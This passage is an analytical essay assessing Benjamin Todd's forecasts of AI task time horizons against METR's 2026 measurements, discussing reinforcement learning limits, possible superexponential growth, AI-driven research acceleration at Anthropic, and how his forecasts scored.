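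Naam disputes that condition. He found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is the most direct challenge to Todd's claim that messy work is only delayed. But four months is only one doubling on the fast trend, so an error at either end could create or hide the difference. The work may also have become harder. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the internal horizon will grow more slowly than the agents' ability.

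In an addendum, Naam responds to criticisms that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. If Anthropic is far ahead, that could help explain the 133-fold gap, which uses the best models available, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare like with like. Naam also complains that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on its research.

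The point about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that are impossible, or that an agent lacks the access to do. If 15% of tasks are like that, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with β = 1, this makes the 80% horizon four times shorter. If 20% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to succeed at all the others. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of a 33-fold gap, though anyone who gives work to an agent still has to deal with those failures.

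Horizons inside OpenAI look much longer at a 50% success rate than at 80%. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours on real research work, 10 to 15 times the 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. Impossible tasks would help explain such a large ratio. If 15% of tasks were impossible, METR's curve would give a ratio of about 11 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 if none were.

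Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. An average time horizon hides such differences, as Todd had warned. They may also explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Those tasks were well defined, and OpenAI's staff still directed the work, chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

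### Tasks that need judgment

In November 2026 METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in its original suite, and some that call for this kind of judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded, and, in another task, score philosophical arguments. The models scored the arguments worse than people did, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised reporting by MIT Technology Review.

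Models were getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR graded newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can now meet METR's minimum standard without being good enough to use.

The improvement is consistent with Todd's view that AI is behind on this kind of work but still progressing. Two grades a year apart don't show how far behind it is, because they can't be turned into a doubling time or compared with the pace on coding tasks. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that much more work was needed. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. If he is right, forecasters will have to keep guessing how fast AI is improving at choosing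 research directions, the part of AI research that matters most to Todd's argument.

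## Whether the trend would last, and how Todd's forecasts fared

Todd thought in March 2025 that METR's line would probably stay straight until 2028. He said it might instead flatten if developers' training methods stopped working on longer tasks, or curve upwards if long tasks turned out to need much the same skills as even longer ones.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Todd thought that "perhaps the most important objection" concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that worked. For a one-hour coding task, a developer can write tests that run in seconds, but an attempt at a three-month project takes far longer, produces only one result to learn from, despite involving thousands of decisions, and may need a person to judge it. So reinforcement learning might explain the fast progress on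 tasks of up to about an hour but stop working on tasks of some greater length.

In that case, Todd wrote, people would have extremely smart assistants but nothing close to autonomous workers, which he thought would be a pretty good outcome for humanity. He answered the objection by saying he had learned from recent AI progress not to bet against straight lines on a graph. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't explain how developers would reward a model for three months of work.

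Cost could also limit progress. When reinforcement learning used only a small share of training's computing power, developers could increase it tenfold without making the whole run much more expensive. Once it takes up a large share, spending on it can grow only as fast as the total budget. If reinforcement learning caused the faster progress since 2024, that pace might not last.

There is some evidence that it did. The speed-up that Epoch AI found was mostly in programming and maths, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch found no similar speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models work without external tools, which recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of results on that benchmark from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

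Length alone has so far been less of an obstacle than Todd feared. By November 2026 the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. But METR measured these on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and Newsroom America's example is choosing a new research direction. The difficulty of checking the work remains a good reason to expect slower progress on messy tasks.

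### Why the line might curve upwards

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. In his original post, Todd asked what skills an AI would lack for multi-year tasks if it could already do multi-month ones. If planning and correcting mistakes are enough for both, an agent might at some point become reliable enough to keep working indefinitely. He thought the acceleration might already have started in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also expects the trend to be superexponential. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates rapidly.

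The difference matters a great deal for forecasts. Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. Then n doublings take

m = D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, r is 0.9, and even an infinite number of doublings takes only 10 × D months. Starting from March 2025, the doublings would end in January 2031 if the first takes seven months, or in July 2028 if it takes four. If r is 0.95, both periods are twice as long. A few years of noisy data aren't enough to determine which value is right, or whether r is below 1 at all.

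Some people argue that the horizon must eventually become infinite, because AI will do things no human could do in any amount of time. They may be right, but their argument doesn't establish when this will happen, and an infinite horizon would have more to do with how METR defines the scale than with any sudden gain in skill.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a more practical reason to expect an upward curve. She wrote that a one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide, because each step depends on everything before it. A month-long software project is fairly easy to divide, and teams nearly always break up projects that take years. Few year-long projects are therefore single tasks in the way that fixing one bug is. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some might divide up a project of any size while others carried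 out the pieces and kept records.

Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project, which a list of assignments doesn't fully convey. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more planning and documentation than human teams do, so she thought the approach might still work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

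A commenter under Todd's spring 2026 post had moved away from the superexponential view over the previous six months. A junior developer who can add a major feature with little supervision is clearly not as good as a senior developer at guiding a project with a million lines of code, so skill at multi-week tasks doesn't fully carry over to longer ones. Junior developers do learn the missing skills, and AI might learn them faster, but the superexponential argument depends on there being very little left to learn.

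The measurements give no clear support for an upward curve either. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It also saw no sign of a slowdown. Fithian found that for tasks that take humans more than 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises roughly with the logarithm of the time humans need. So later doublings don't seem to get easier within METR's range. Neither result covers tasks that take months, where the argument would matter most.

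Partly because of this disagreement, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stopped relying on time horizons alone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They were forecasting when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They didn't know what time horizon this would require, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added one forecast that extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers and another that extrapolates revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Their overall median forecasts still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

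### What METR found in 2026

Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In its January revision, METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR then compared the doubling times on the two sets of tasks.

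| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. On the revised tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. But recent models improved at a faster pace on both sets of tasks, so the revision can't explain the whole speed-up.

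The revised suite soon became too easy as well. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in it that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time. By early March, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

In November METR reported results on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that those of public models reached up to 27 hours on these tasks.

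A horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about 7 hours by November 2026 if it had doubled every seven months. Reaching 27 hours in those 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling steadily every four months would have brought the horizon to 32 hours. If the first doubling had taken four months and each later one 10% less time than the last, it would have reached 96 hours.

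Progress was therefore much faster than the long-run trend, but these figures don't show that it kept getting faster. METR's figure of 3.6 months also falls between its January estimates of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024.

The 27 hours and the original one hour come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Even if the 27 hours were 2.3 times too long and the original hour were correct, the doubling time would be 5.6 months, still shorter than seven. The doubling time itself might be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to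 its most skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it was to predict even one year ahead. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By March, after seeing Opus 4.6's result, she thought that forecast was far too low and expected more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast, but she was predicting results on tasks like those in the older suite, and METR had moved to harder ones.

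### Todd's test for an acceleration

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd still called METR's time horizon his favourite single benchmark because it covers the coding and AI research tasks most relevant to a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with striking hacking abilities, two months after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the model looked like six months of progress in about two.

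METR had not yet published a result for Mythos, so Todd estimated one from the correlation between METR's horizons and Anthropic's index. He expected a horizon of about 40 hours at a 50% success rate and about six hours at 80%. METR's longest task was only 30 hours, so it could not properly check the 40-hour estimate. Todd therefore called the 80% figure "a key thing to watch".

Todd considered four explanations for the jump:

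- It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up after a period behind the trend.
- Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it couldn't repeat each time. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that the model was about five times as large.
- AI could be learning general skills for long tasks, in which case progress would keep accelerating.
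- AI could be making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

He thought the first two were the most plausible. He doubted the fourth because he estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

METR added Mythos to its results page in May. Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos Hits 3 Hour METR Horizon* gives its 80% horizon as three hours and six minutes, which agrees with Todd's later statement that AI reached three hours in April. Mythos failed his test, reaching only half of what he expected. It was still a large jump from Opus 4.6's horizon of about one hour, but Opus 4.6 had been on the trend or slightly below it. The 80% horizon was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 14 months before Mythos, so it doubled in just under four months on average. The result fits the faster trend that began in 2024 and doesn't require a further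 acceleration.

The miss also gives some support to Naam's criticism of forecasts that convert index scores into time horizons. Todd used Anthropic's index, which he thought contained more agentic coding tasks than Epoch's and so should have matched METR's results fairly well. His estimate was still twice the measured figure.

Evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came later in the year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, well above Todd's spring estimate of 1.2. These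 forecasters all now expected AI systems that were better at research than the best humans to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

Todd may have been right about Mythos in the spring and still have underestimated how soon the feedback loop would become noticeable. But Anthropic's redactions make the evidence hard for outsiders to judge, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A speed-up from AI doing more of the research is also different from the superexponential argument, which holds that horizons would curve upwards even without it.

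### How Todd scored his own forecasts

In October, Todd (2026) reviewed his record in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most forecasters had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd had also underestimated progress, although many readers of his 2025 article had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

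In that article, Todd predicted a time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 passed that in February at a 50% success rate. After joining LEAP, a forecasting panel, in August 2025, he also forecast a six-hour horizon at an 80% success rate for the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine hours. Most forecasters expected three hours, which AI reached in April.

Todd judged in October that his LEAP forecast "seems on track". The horizon had been three hours in April, so the forecast required only one more doubling in eight months. METR's 27-hour figure doesn't show whether he was right, because it is a 50% horizon and the gap between 50% and 80% horizons varies so much. A 27-hour horizon at 50% implies nearly seven hours at 80% using Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of four to one, but only about two hours using Opus 4.6's ratio of 14 to one.

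His other LEAP forecasts had mixed results. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year before then. His forecasts for the 80% horizon, AI's share of work tasks and AI company revenue were all within his ranges or could still end up within them. Revenue was the only forecast he thought might have been too optimistic.

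Todd gave two main reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or fade, so he often chose a number halfway between those two outcomes. Progress then stayed on the faster trend. His 2025 article's time horizon forecast was even more cautious because it followed the trend of doubling every seven months. Doubling every four months from the same starting point would have given 32 hours instead of six.

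He had also misread what small gains on benchmarks meant. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points will expect the next step to be similarly small. Todd said he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

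He was furthest off on mathematical discovery. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. In his October review he wrote that AI seemed to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians had yet to validate the result formally, which could take several years. He added that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, which is also why he had warned in March 2025 that research insights might be a long way off. That warning now looks too cautious for maths, though proofs are much easier to check than most research ideas.

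Todd correctly forecast in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while" even as progress on benchmarks sped up. Eighteen months later, he found that AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment.
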